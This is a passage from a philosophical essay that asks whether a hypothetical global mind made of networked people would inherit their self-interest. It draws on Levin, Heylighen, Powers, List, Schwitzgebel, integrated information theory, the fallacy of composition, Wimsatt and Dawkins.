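But Levin's use of "selfish" risks making the word meaningless. A skin cell that dies for the good of the body gains nothing. If it still counts as selfish because the body is its real self, then a soldier who dies for his country is selfish too, since one can say that his country is his real self. One could redescribe any sacrifice this way. Self-interest requires a conflict with somebody else's good, and Levin removes the conflict by treating everyone concerned as a single self.

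Levin's partial answer is that the boundary isn't arbitrary, because it depends on what information passes between the cells. Experimenters can change that information and see whether the cells' behaviour changes too. This works fairly well for cells, but nobody has found a human equivalent of a gap junction. People connected by email and the web receive messages, which they can disbelieve, ignore or use against the sender.

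Levin thinks his principles probably extend to swarms of whole animals, such as bees and termites. He predicted that swarms would fall for some of the same illusions and make some of the same irrational choices as brains, and he cites studies that found this in ants and slime moulds. These findings are some evidence that groups can process information as brains do, but weaker evidence that an ant's self has grown to the size of its colony. They also tell us little about people, who are much less closely bound to their societies than ants are.

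### What a non-human individual might want

Suppose a global mind had goals of its own, in Levin's sense. It might, for example, aim to keep the composition of the atmosphere steady for ten thousand years. It could pursue this without any interest in wealth, status or revenge, so its individualism would not resemble the kind Russell complained about.

People might not like a non-human individualism any better than a human one. A body replaces its skin cells while preserving the skin, and Levin points out that the goals of such tissues outlast the cells that serve them. A global mind might likewise take excellent care of humanity while caring very little for individual people. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected a global brain to develop automatic defences, like the cells in our brains that clear away damaged tissue. They didn't discuss what would happen to people if these defences wrongly treated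 them as damage.

Levin sees no upper limit to the size of a light cone, which measures how far a system's goals extend. He suggests that a being with a large enough one could be directly concerned about the welfare of each of a great many individuals, and he compares this with the Buddhist idea of Buddhahood. But the light cone measures only the reach of goals, and a large one can contain cruel goals as well as kind ones. For example, a dictator who plans for the next century has a larger light cone than a nurse who thinks only about tonight's patients.

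People also might not notice any of this. Mayer-Kress and Barczys wondered whether we could sense a global brain, since single neurons presumably know nothing of the thoughts they help to create. They suggested looking for bursts of synchronised activity on the Internet. One of their examples was RSA-129, a cryptography problem thought unsolvable until students at MIT and some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it over eight months. But RSA-129 is not an example of a goal that only the whole had, because each volunteer could know the goal and choose to help, which the cells in a tadpole's face cannot do.

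### Whether people would remain distinct

A larger self need not absorb the smaller selves inside it. Levin thinks most living things consist of nested selves whose goals sometimes conflict. An inner self survives only to the extent that it restricts the flow of information from its neighbours. If this also holds for people, the members of a global mind would remain separate selves as long as they had limited access to one another's thoughts. The global mind would need this separation, because too much sharing produces what Levin calls a "homogenous soup" without the differentiated parts that thinking requires. Mayer-Kress and Barczys likewise considered the variety of nerve cells and brain regions critical to what a brain can do.

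In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin held that union makes its members more distinct, whether they are cells in a body or people in a society. He distinguished individuality, which sets a person apart from others, from personality, which he thought could grow only through union with them. Egoists, in his view, confuse the two and cut themselves off from the union that would complete them. He thought this union had to be one of love, which joins people through what is most personal in each of them.

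If Teilhard is right, people could lose much of their individualism, as Goertzel expected, without losing anything worth having. But Teilhard's example of the cells doesn't support his view, because specialisation makes the kinds of cell more distinct and the members of each kind more replaceable. A muscle cell and a nerve cell differ far more than two amoebas do, yet one muscle cell is much like the next, and the body can usually do without any particular one. Similarly, a factory that turns farmers into welders and clerks increases the variety of jobs without necessarily making any of the farmers more of a person.

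Garrido wanted people to kill a society that became an organism, but he made an exception for a system that enlarged the power and freedom of every individual. He thought such a system might be possible if people built it "in the emotional domain of love", which is close to Teilhard's condition. Neither explained how billions of people who will never meet could love one another, and Niebuhr would have doubted that they could.

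## The case that the whole would have no interests of its own

Heylighen thought a global mind would want only what people want. In the FAQ he wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000, he says that the global brain is not autonomous and would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. Levin and Goertzel, by contrast, both leave room for a global mind that wants things no person wants.

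Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, which supplies whatever the public demands. If the public wanted less pollution, the global brain would lead people towards cleaner products while still serving each user's private tastes. On this view, the whole would not inherit self-interest in sense (a), but it would in sense (b), in which it serves its members' selfish wishes. Heylighen writes that the network would help people reach their goals, good or bad, so one person might use it to find a cure for his cancer and another to build a bomb or start a hate group.

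Two other claims in the same FAQ weaken his assurance that people could stop using the network. He argues that those who join will gain such an advantage that others will have to follow, and that something like a global brain will probably evolve whether people want it or not. Everyone could leave in principle, but anyone who left alone would be at a disadvantage. Even so, a system outside anyone's control need not have goals. A traffic jam has none, although no single driver can end it.

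The FAQ's main claim is harder to reconcile with its account of emotions. Heylighen defines an emotion as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders its goals, and says that in this sense the global brain will have emotions about events that affect "the GB's goals". For example, a new virus would set millions of people looking for information. He also mentions the collective grief at the death of Princess Diana. But "the GB's goals" may just mean humanity's goals, and both examples fit that reading. People look up a virus because they don't want to catch it, and individual people felt all of the grief over Diana.

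The shorthand works less well for self-awareness. Heylighen sees no obstacle in principle to letting the web's algorithms monitor and improve themselves, but warns that people would have to make sure the system did not develop in a way they didn't want. They would hardly need this precaution if the system could only ever have humanity's goals.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, moved further from the FAQ. He models global society as an organism that constantly produces its own parts, since people and machines make more people and machines. An organism's particular goals, he writes, are subordinate to the survival and reproduction of its organisation. He treats the police, the courts and the army as society's immune system, which deals with criminals as well as foreign enemies. The goal of survival could conflict with the members' wishes. If most people wanted to dismantle the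 network and go back to farming, a system with that goal would resist them. Heylighen can avoid the contradiction because he asks only how far it is useful to model society as an organism, so the survival goal may belong to the model and not to society.

### Whether a firm can want anything

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, denied that societies control anything. His theory explains behaviour as an organism's effort to keep what it perceives close to what it prefers. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, list what control requires on his definition, using parts that even a thermostat has: a goal, a sensor, a comparator that measures the gap between the goal and what the sensor detects, and an effector that acts to close that gap. Powers accepted that social systems exist, but held that none of them has a unified goal or common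 perceptions, and that the individual person is therefore the highest level of control.

Powers (1992) argued in *Social control (systems)*, a message to an email list, that each component of an organism's control system does one part of the job "AND NOTHING ELSE". A muscle contracts, and a nerve ending signals how strongly it is being stimulated. People in a company, by contrast, have opinions about its policy and many aims unrelated to work, so their managers cannot count on them to obey or to report truthfully.

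A biscuit company seems to have all four parts. The chief executive sets a profit target, the accountants measure the profit, the finance director compares it with the target, and the bakers carry out the resulting orders. Then head office orders cheaper flour. The bakers find that it ruins the biscuits, so they keep using the old kind and tell head office what it wants to hear. Powers wrote that this was the main way of operating in every company he had worked in. He thought it saved companies from their managers' disastrous decisions, while the managers saw the result they wanted and believed their decisions had produced it.

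His premise about specialised parts is too strong even for bodies. Some cells in the pancreas control blood sugar very well by both measuring it and releasing the insulin that lowers it. His description of companies also gives his opponents an argument. The bakers reach the profit target by a route that nobody ordered, much as the organs of Levin's tadpoles reached their proper places by unusual routes. Powers answers that the goal belongs to the employees, who have decided, in their own interests, to support the company. Without that commitment, he says, the company falls into conflict and eventually fails.

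Many countries have a central bank that aims to keep inflation near two per cent. Over forty years the bank's entire staff will retire, and their successors may care much more about their salaries than about prices, yet the bank will still raise interest rates when inflation climbs too far. This makes it hard to say that the goal belongs to the employees, so Powers's denial seems too sweeping, at least for some parts of a state. But the bank usually gets its target from a law or a government, just as a thermostat gets its setting from a householder, and it controls inflation without having an interest of its own in doing so.

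Humanity as a whole does much worse on the four-part test. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave the world's governments a common temperature goal and a regular review of their progress towards it. Thousands of weather stations and satellites supply the measurements. The effector, the part that acts to reach the goal, is weak because each government decides its own cuts in emissions and may ignore the review. Each government can also report what the others want to hear.

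Followers of Powers can explain much social pressure without a collective controller. Busseniers (2015), in *Is external control important for internal control?*, describes McClelland's view that social power is alignment. When many people pursue the same goal, anyone who wants something different finds it hard to act, even if nobody is stopping him. A guest who hates a wedding custom may go along with it for this reason, and the wedding party doesn't need a mind of its own for this to happen.

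Heylighen and Campbell took a position between that of Powers and that of Turchin, who regarded society as a superorganism. They thought that social organisations obey laws of their own but have much less definite boundaries than cells or ant nests. It isn't clear whether an employee watching television at home is still part of the firm. They defined social control as any constraint that makes people act more to the benefit of their social system than they otherwise would. By this definition, almost every society has some control. But the definition assumes that a social system can benefit, which someone who denies that it has interests would dispute.

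### Control with nobody in charge

In a later paper, *The Economy as a Distributed, Learning Control System*, Heylighen tried to answer Powers in his own terms by finding a control loop in the market. Demand is the goal, and supply is what the system perceives. The price is the error signal, since it rises when people want more than they can get. The action is the extra effort producers put into making the product when its price rises. Scarce raw materials are an outside disturbance, like cold weather for a thermostat.

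If *r* is demand, *p* supply, *a* effort and *d* the scarcity of resources, the simplest version of his model has two equations:

*a* = *K*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *E*(*a* − *d*)

*K* measures how strongly producers respond to a shortage, and *E* how much a change in effort or scarcity alters supply. Together the equations give a supply of *p* = (*KEr* − *Ed*)/(1 + *KE*). Suppose demand (*r*) is 100, scarcity (*d*) is 20 and *E* is 1. If *K* is 1, supply is 40, and doubling the scarcity cuts it to 30. If *K* is 99, supply is 98.8, and doubling the scarcity cuts it only to 98.6. As *K* grows, supply approaches demand and scarcity has little effect on it.

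Heylighen illustrates this with water for crops. In a poor Ethiopian farming community, the water supply depends mostly on rain, so *K* is small and there is little control. In California, farmers who need more water soon get it, because the region has the money and the pumps to bring it from far away. He concludes that a developed economy is definitely a control system, though no person or institution is in charge of it.

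This is a reasonable answer to Powers's claim that there is no control above the individual, but it does not give the market any self-interest, because consumers supply the goal. Even that goal depends partly on how one describes the market. Heylighen and Campbell had earlier defined demand as what people want beyond what is already available, which made demand part of the error, and they found no goal in the market. Heylighen found one after he redefined demand as everything people are willing and able to buy.

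The word "able" also matters for sense (b). A hungry family without money adds nothing to demand, so a global brain that worked like a market would serve rich people's wishes far better than poor people's. Calling its goals "humanity's" would be an overstatement. There are also proofs that many people's combined demands need not match what any one rational buyer would want.

### Acting selfishly and having something to lose

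Powers and Heylighen were arguing about behaviour. A system behaves self-interestedly if it works to preserve or enlarge itself and lets others bear the harm. It has a welfare if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters to the system itself. If the country in the river valley kept its dam shut after its citizens had become generous, that would be evidence of self-interested behaviour, but not that full reservoirs matter to the country itself.

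The downstream farmers lose their crops whether or not the country has a welfare of its own, so they only need to know how it behaves. The question matters when someone has to decide whether the country's good should count for anything against the farmers'. It also matters to Garrido's proposal to kill a society that became an organism. If the organism had no welfare, killing it could wrong the people who depended on it but not the organism itself.

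The philosopher Christian List thinks that groups can behave self-interestedly without feeling anything. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015, published in *Noûs* in 2018) defines an agent as anything with states that represent its surroundings, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm or a court can be a group agent, unlike the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket. List adds that corporations often fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested person better, and "to a scarier extent", than most people do.

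List argues that group agents exist on the grounds that the best scientific theories of how firms behave treat them as agents, and we should normally believe in the things our best theories refer to. Powers could reply that such theories only simplify the conduct of executives and employees. A theory can be useful without being literally true, as maps that treat the earth as flat are useful to hikers. Even if List is right about firms, his argument gives little support to a global agent, because it is hard to think of a successful theory that predicts what humanity will do by treating it as one agent.

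People can also act together without forming an agent. When two friends carry a piano downstairs, each intends to help, and the pair need not have an intention of its own.

List distinguishes two things people call consciousness. Awareness means having information and being able to use it. The FBI can be aware of a suspect, and a university closed for the holidays may "wake up" to deal with a scandal. Experience is what it feels like to see red or be in pain. List thinks groups can clearly have awareness, but he finds it much more doubtful that they have experience. The FAQ says the global brain will have feelings and be conscious, but it defines these terms only by goals and reactions, so it is describing awareness.

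Whether a group has experience depends on which physical or functional states produce experience, and List considers several proposals. If every agent had experience, thermostats might have it too. Requiring a mammal's brain would rule out groups, but also intelligent aliens. Global workspace theory locates consciousness in a system that gathers information from many sources and shares it with all its parts. A suitably organised group could therefore be conscious, though List suspects that the theory explains only awareness rather than experience.

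Ordinary opinion tends to support his view. He cites a study by Knobe and Prinz in which participants were much more willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings. He also cites later work by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggesting that this intuition varies with culture, so the intuition is weak evidence about groups.

List believes his conclusion supports a difference in moral status between groups and individuals. That difference follows easily if welfare consists of good and bad experiences. Some philosophers instead identify welfare with getting what one wants, and by that standard a firm that has desires in List's sense could be badly off without feeling anything. Philosophers who hold this view must explain why a thermostat in a cold room is not badly off too.

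### The argument for a conscious United States

Materialists hold that people are conscious because the matter in them is organised in the right way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that anyone who believes this should probably accept that the United States has experiences of its own, beyond those of its citizens. He admits that this conclusion is bizarre, but points out that much of physics is too.

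He begins with two imaginary species. Supersquids are highly intelligent sea animals whose brains are spread over a thousand limbs. The limbs can detach and hunt far apart while light signals keep the animal's thinking united. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, and they join companies, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare. In place of neurons they have ten million insects, none of which knows anything about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists should regard both species as conscious, and he builds on them as follows:

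1. Consciousness depends on how matter is organised.
2. A creature that behaved much as we do would be conscious even if its parts were far apart or were themselves animals.
3. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require much intelligence.
4. The United States is organised, in the relevant ways, at least as well as a rabbit.
5. So the United States is probably conscious.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth premise. Schwitzgebel first compares the number of connections in a brain with the number between people. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with around a thousand connections each, or 10^14 in all. The United States has some 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, the total is again 10^14. The match is no more convincing than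 Russell's comparison of populations, since light falling on a retina is not obviously a connection between two people. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, and that a huge download would not be conscious.

Schwitzgebel's better evidence is how the United States behaves. He calls the country "flexibly self-protecting and self-preserving". It expanded into Native American territory as its population grew, responded to the attacks by Al Qaeda, and watches for asteroids. It also keeps track of itself, for example through the census. If a single entity does all this, some of its behavior is plainly group-level self-interest, and on Schwitzgebel's view the entity may also feel something while it acts. He doesn't specify what it would feel. An angry nation can impose an embargo, but it has no face to go red, and its anger might not feel anything like ours.

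Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections. Fred Dretske thought a nation's representations depend on the conscious states of other beings, which makes them mere conventions, like the marks that turn a column of mercury into a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the nation, whereas the thermometer's users are outside it. Daniel Dennett considered it misleading to call something so unlike a person conscious. That may be good advice about how to talk, but it does not settle whether the United States feels anything.

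The most damaging suggestion, which David Chalmers raised but did not endorse, is that a nation's abilities may come mainly from the abilities of its members and only slightly from the way they interact. If two clever little people sat in an anthead's hump and ran it by talking to each other, nearly all the thinking would go on inside the two of them, and there would be little reason to credit the anthead with a third mind. A brain is different because no neuron can think, so its thinking must come from the connections between neurons. The United States seems to fall between these cases. Its foreign policy is clever largely because it employs clever diplomats, but no diplomat could run the whole economy.

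Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looked for a principle that would let materialists reject the conclusion that the country is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objected that the principle was ad hoc, might not rule out consciousness in existing groups, and would make a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

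Even if Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, his argument may not apply to a global mind. He says the country probably does more things than any individual person does, and that it may differ from humanity as a whole in this respect. Humanity doesn't send diplomats or fight wars as a unit, so it mostly lacks the behaviour that supports the fourth premise.

### One consciousness at a time

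List bases his own conclusion on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, which roughly means how much the whole does beyond what its parts would do separately. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. People's brains are far more tightly integrated than the groups people form, so people would be conscious and their groups would not.

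Tononi did not always rule out looser groups. As Schwitzgebel noted in his 2012 blog post *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection*, Tononi's work from 2004 to 2009 excluded a system only if it was part of a more tightly integrated one. The United States therefore remained a candidate for consciousness, even though each of its citizens is more integrated than the country is.

Tononi defends the stricter rule partly for its simplicity and partly because it seems absurd that two people could create a third consciousness by talking to each other. Schwitzgebel finds this appeal to absurdity strange in a theory on which even a single light sensor is very slightly conscious. He also describes an election with so many voters and ballot questions that the electorate comes to integrate more information than any brain. Under Tononi's rule, all the voters would then lose consciousness, although they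 would go on behaving and talking as before, and a single extra postal vote might be enough to cause the change.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that having the most of anything depends on what else exists. A woman can stop being the tallest person in a room just because someone taller walks in. Under the exclusion rule, one physical system could likewise be conscious while an exact copy of it was not, because the copy was part of something more integrated. Blackmon thinks the theory must give up the rule if consciousness is to depend only on the system that has it. Cerullo, in *The Problem with Phi*, argues that Tononi never justifies the principle that connects integrated information with consciousness. List calls his own argument tentative because it depends on a theory that is still controversial.

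The theory does not permanently rule out group experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismissed it too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. It adds that a group's experience would probably differ substantially from its members'. A global mind might then have a welfare without inheriting anyone's idea of a good life.

If the exclusion rule is true, however, a global mind and its members could never have conscious interests at the same time. While its members were conscious, the global mind would feel nothing, so it could not enjoy anything it gained by harming them. If it became more integrated than they were, it would gain consciousness and they would lose it, so it could not make them suffer. It could still make animals outside the network suffer, because they would remain conscious.

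## Whether self-interest is a property that passes from parts to wholes

Even if a global mind could have interests of its own, despite Powers's doubts and Tononi's exclusion rule, it would not have to pursue them selfishly just because its members were selfish. Russell feared that human self-centredness would carry over into the global brain, while Goertzel, summarising Mayer-Kress, thought this fear contradicted itself. Both relied on unstated assumptions about how the traits of parts affect those of wholes.

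### The missing step in Russell's argument

In numbered steps, Russell's fear that the trait itself would carry over looks like this:

1. People will be the parts of the global brain.
2. People are self-centred.
3. So the global brain will be self-centred.
4. A self-centred global brain will probably destroy itself.
5. So, unless people change, the global brain will probably destroy itself.

Step 3 does not follow from the two premises before it. Russell needs another premise, such as "anything with self-centred parts is itself self-centred", but he never states one. A queue at a bus stop is a counterexample to that version. The people in it may all be selfish, but the queue isn't, because it does not pursue anything. A more cautious version would be that wholes like the global brain are usually self-centred if their parts are. That may be true, but it is a claim about how organisms and societies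 work, so describing what people are like is not enough to establish it.

Russell could drop the step and argue, as with the fishing fleet, that selfish members would ruin the whole without making it selfish. He would keep his conclusion, but it would no longer depend on the whole inheriting its members' self-interest.

### Two meanings of "individualism"

Mayer-Kress's argument, as Goertzel understood it, has these steps:

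1. A system is individualistic if it has more freedom than the systems inside it and the systems that contain it.
2. A global brain would contain people and constrain them.
3. So people would no longer be individualistic.
4. The global brain would have nothing above it, so it would be individualistic in its own, non-human way.
5. So it is self-contradictory to fear that the global brain would inherit human self-centredness.

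The first four steps fit together reasonably well. Self-centredness appears only in the fifth, as if it meant the same thing as individualism. But individualism can mean either freedom from constraint or putting oneself first, and neither implies the other. The country in the river valley could be free without being selfish, and a prisoner can be selfish.

A miser's body controls when his cells divide and what they do, but this does not make him any less selfish. If anything, it helps him pursue his own interests, because without that control he would soon be seriously ill. A global brain could likewise keep people under strict control and be as selfish as Russell feared, so his view does not contradict itself.

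Russell would not contradict himself even if freedom and selfishness were the same thing, because a whole can inherit a trait from its parts and keep it after they lose it. For example, greedy people might write the rules for a global network, and the network might go on applying those rules after its discipline had made their descendants less greedy.

However, Mayer-Kress's reply exposes a weakness in Russell's second premise. If joining a global brain changed people, as joining a body changed cells, their present selfishness would be poor evidence that the global brain would be selfish, even if selfishness always passed from parts to wholes.

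### Wooden chairs and cheap chairs

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) reports that economists as different as Paul Samuelson and Henry Hazlitt thought the fallacy common, while the textbook writer Howard Kahane thought real examples worth discussing were unusual. Russell's third step looks like such an example.

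Some inferences from parts to wholes are good. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. But if all the parts are cheap, the chair may still be expensive. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of a chair by the designer Gerrit Rietveld, made from materials that cost relatively little. They ask two questions about a property to determine whether it passes from parts to wholes.

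A property passes reliably from parts to wholes only if it is neither relative nor dependent on structure. A relative property involves a comparison. A big mouse, for example, is still a small animal. A machine with light parts may be heavy, because people compare the parts with other parts and the machine with other machines. A structure-dependent property depends on how the parts fit together. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but combined as table salt they are safe to eat.

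| | Does not depend on structure | Depends on structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Involves no comparison** | white, wooden: passes up | triangular, poisonous: may not |
| **Involves a comparison** | heavy, small: may not | strong, poor: may not |

"Selfish" seems to be a relative term in everyday use. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst class most words for people's characters as relative, and people judge countries and individuals by different standards. A country that gives one per cent of its income to foreigners is considered generous, but a rich man who gives away one per cent of his may not be. So a nation whose people are selfish by the standard for individuals could be generous by the standard for nations.

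The sense of self-interest used here avoids this difficulty because it does not require a comparison with what is normal. But it still depends on structure, since a whole cannot pursue anything unless its parts work together in some way. Ten million selfish people who never deal with one another do not pursue anything as a unit. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the similar example of a cabinet that may be irresolute even though every minister is resolute, because the ministers are resolute about different things.

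That example concerns the reverse mistake, the fallacy of division, which is inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it. Inferring that citizens are selfish because their nation is selfish would be the same mistake, and Niebuhr warns against it in his account of patriotism.

Their test is limited because a word alone does not show whether the property it names depends on structure. Classifying "poisonous" requires some knowledge of chemistry, and classifying "selfish" likewise requires some knowledge of groups. The test therefore cannot replace an investigation of how groups behave, though it does show that Russell needed one.

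### Four conditions for a mere sum

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt offers a more detailed test. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets four conditions that a property of a whole must meet if it is to be a mere sum of the properties of its parts:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. It changes at most in amount, and not in kind, when someone adds or removes parts.
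3. It stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and regroups the pieces.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions. Stirring a bag of sugar doesn't change its weight, and two bags weigh twice as much as one. Very few other properties meet all four. Even volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Mass is the only property in Wimsatt's table of examples that is truly a sum.

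The country in the river valley can serve as a test of self-interest.

The way a group's members are organized can change whether the group is able to act selfishly, even if the members themselves stay equally selfish. A country might need tax revenue to build a dam that would take its neighbour's water. If its tax collectors draw a fixed salary and nobody checks their books, they take bribes, and the country can't pay for the dam. If they keep a share of whatever they collect, they collect the taxes, and the country can build it.

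The number of people in a group also changes the kind of result they produce, not just its size. Two selfish farmers who share a well can watch each other and reach an agreement. A million who share an aquifer cannot, and they may drain it.

How people are grouped matters even more. Suppose the country merges with its neighbour, and everyone still wants exactly what they wanted before. The farmers who lose their crops are now fellow citizens, so one country's selfishness towards another has become a quarrel within a single country.

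As for the fourth condition, selfish people often hinder one another. If factory owners want the river for their turbines and landowners want it for their fields, each side may block the other's plan, and the water will keep flowing down to the neighbour.

Self-interest therefore fails on all four counts, and one failure would have been enough. The average selfishness of the citizens comes close to passing, since a pollster could calculate it from individual scores without knowing how the country is run. But a high average would mean that the country was full of selfish people, not that the country itself was selfish, although the phrase "a selfish nation" can mean either.

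### Why selfishness seems to add up

Wimsatt also explains why people so often see sums where there are none. In his example, three amplifiers that multiply the strength of a signal by 2, 3 and 5 are connected in a row. Together they multiply it by 30 in any order, so their arrangement appears not to matter. But the row is itself an arrangement. If two amplifiers are instead placed side by side, and their outputs are added and sent through the third, it matters which amplifier goes where. With the 2 and the 3 side by side, the signal is multiplied by (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. With the 2 and the 5 side by side, it is multiplied by (2 + 5) × 3 = 21.

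The example of the fishing fleet is misleading in the same way. When the sea is open to everyone, selfish crews deplete the cod, and more crews deplete it faster, so the damage seems to be just the sum of their selfishness. If each crew owned a fixed, sellable share of the catch, the same crews might have a selfish reason to protect the cod. Someone who has only seen open seas could easily blame the depletion on the fishermen's characters alone.

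Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, even if it can be explained from the parts. No component of an electronic oscillator oscillates by itself, but the components do so when connected in a closed circuit, and engineers can calculate the frequency from their properties. If a global mind turned out to be selfish, its selfishness would be emergent in this sense. People's motives might help to explain it, but only together with an account of how those people affected one another.

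The explanation could still be harder to find than an engineer's. Wimsatt uses the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed systems, such as circuits, and evolved ones. An engineer can test a circuit's components separately and rely on them to behave the same way in the circuit. The parts of an evolved system have developed together, and it may not even be clear what the parts are. Human society seems closer to an evolved system.

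### Whose good is "my good"?

Self-interest, unlike wood or weight, is directed at whoever has it. A wooden chair is wooden in the same way its legs are. But if Anna and Boris are both selfish, Anna wants what is good for Anna and Boris wants what is good for Boris. They have the same kind of motive but want different things, which is why they quarrel.

Suppose a man finds his neighbour's will, which leaves everything to "my wife", copies it word for word and signs it. The same words will leave his money to a different woman, or to nobody if he is a bachelor.

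A global mind that took over its members' selfishness would be like the copyist. If it kept the wording of their aim, it would pursue "my good", but "my" would now refer to the global mind. No member, including Anna and Boris, had ever wanted the global mind to prosper at other people's expense. If it kept the original beneficiaries instead, it would pursue Anna's good and Boris's, which is sense (b) of inheriting. If Powers was right that nothing above the individual has aims of its own, "my good" would refer to nothing, as in the bachelor's case.

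A group therefore cannot acquire self-interest simply by copying its members' motives. Something has to redirect those motives towards the group's interests. Patriotism can do this, since a patriot wants his country to prosper, and so can a salary tied to a firm's profits. But in neither case does the members' self-interest alone make the group self-interested. A patriot may be unselfish, and an employee who works hard for a bonus might work just as hard for a charity that paid one.

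This objection does not prove that a whole with selfish members will be unselfish, since the whole might acquire self-interest from some other source. The members' selfishness would then be a coincidence, or at most one cause among several, and "inherit" would be the wrong word.

### Selfish genes and unselfish animals

Genes are a well-known biological example of selfish parts that make up a whole that need not be selfish. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins called a gene selfish if its effects help it spread at the expense of its rivals. He defined selfishness by effects rather than motives, so he could apply the word to both genes and animals.

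Suppose a rare gene makes a ground squirrel shriek when it sees a predator. The shriek draws the predator's attention and the squirrel dies, but three of its brothers and sisters escape. Each of them has a one in two chance of having inherited the same gene from the same parent. The gene has lost one copy and saved one and a half on average, so it will tend to spread. By Dawkins's definition the gene is selfish and the squirrel is not, since it gave up its life for others. Dawkins thought that genes more often produce selfish animals, so one cannot infer from the selfishness of the genes whether an animal will be selfish.

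The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in "Gene-Juggling" (1979), writing that genes could no more be selfish than atoms could be jealous. She thought selfishness required a motive, and she accused Dawkins of passing off a claim about human nature as a claim about genes. Dawkins replied in 1981 that he had plainly defined selfishness and that his definition did not involve motives.

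Dawkins was right about his definition, but Midgley had a point about the word, and he later conceded something close to it. In the first edition he wrote that people are "born selfish", which does not follow from anything he said about genes. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition he called the remark misleading and asked readers to mentally delete it. He had explained at length how selfish genes can build unselfish animals, yet he still went from selfish genes to selfish people, so it is not surprising that others make the same kind of mistake when they talk about societies.

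The parallel is limited because Russell was worried about people's motives, and genes have none. The squirrel's sacrifice is also a narrow kind of unselfishness, since it evolved to help relatives likely to carry the same gene. If a global mind were kind for similar reasons, it might be kind only when that benefited its members.

### Whether a whole could feel what its parts feel

On one theory, a good deal might pass directly from the members to the whole. In *Combining Minds* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that a conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts, and that its experiences can sometimes be mere combinations of theirs. Schwitzgebel (2021), in a review also titled *Combining Minds*, explains that Roelofs thinks consciousness combines roughly as mass does. A person can weigh 70 kilos while his brain weighs 1.5, and neither weight excludes the other. Roelofs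 applies the idea even to electrons, which on this view have very simple experiences.

Mass is the one clear case of a sum in Wimsatt's table, so this looks like what Russell needs. Roelofs's principle of Experience Inheritance holds that when a part has an experience, the whole has that same experience. A common objection is that experiences are private, so two people can have the same kind of experience but never share a single one. Roelofs answers that this is less obvious for beings that overlap, such as two people who share part of a brain.

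Schwitzgebel finds it too implausible that electrons are conscious, though he does not rule it out. Roelofs also develops a conditional version of the principle, on which a whole has its parts' experiences only when the parts stand in the right functional relations. Someone who doubts that electrons are conscious can still accept this version. Some such condition seems necessary because, as The Brains Blog's *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* points out, nobody would ordinarily call the solar system conscious, even though it contains a conscious brain. Roelofs expects loosely organised wholes, perhaps including companies and nations, to have either no consciousness or a very indeterminate kind, in which many people's conflicting experiences blend together.

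Even if a global mind shared all its members' experiences, it might not share their motives, because a motive also disposes someone to act. Roelofs (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, notes that if people can want things unconsciously, then the feeling of wanting something is not essential to wanting it. A global mind might feel all its members' greed without being disposed to act on it. It would also feel their pity, so sharing their experiences would give no reason to expect greed to prevail.

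It is also unclear what "I" refers to in a thought that the whole and its parts share. Roelofs discusses a person who thinks "I weigh 60 kilos". If the person's head is conscious too, it has the same thought, but it does not weigh 60 kilos. One solution is that "I" refers to whichever being is having the thought, so the thought is true of the person and false of the head. Another is that "I" always refers to one privileged being, perhaps the largest or the best organised. Roelofs prefers a more complicated solution, in which each part refers both to itself and to the whole, and in effect thinks "I am this 60-kilo person, or a closely connected part of it".

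What "I" refers to in a shared thought makes a great difference to whether a global mind is selfish. Suppose two fishermen each think "I want the last cod", and a global mind shares both thoughts. If "I" refers to the global mind in both, the thoughts don't conflict, because each is a desire for the global mind to have the cod. If "I" refers to the fisherman who has the thought, the global mind contains a wish for one man to have the cod and a wish for the other to have it, which would make it torn rather than selfish. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, describes something similar inside a single person, whose conflicting personas all depend on the same set of underlying mental processes.

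Roelofs's preferred solution also requires the parts to be so well coordinated that each perceives the others' actions as its own. The thesis compares such parts to slavishly deferential employees who don't bother to distinguish their own work from the institution's. The fishermen are nothing like this, since each knows which boat is his. If people became like those employees, they might come to mean the whole when they thought "my good", and the global mind could then be self-interested by sharing their thoughts. But by then its members would no longer be selfish in the way that worried Russell.

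### Bad arguments with true conclusions

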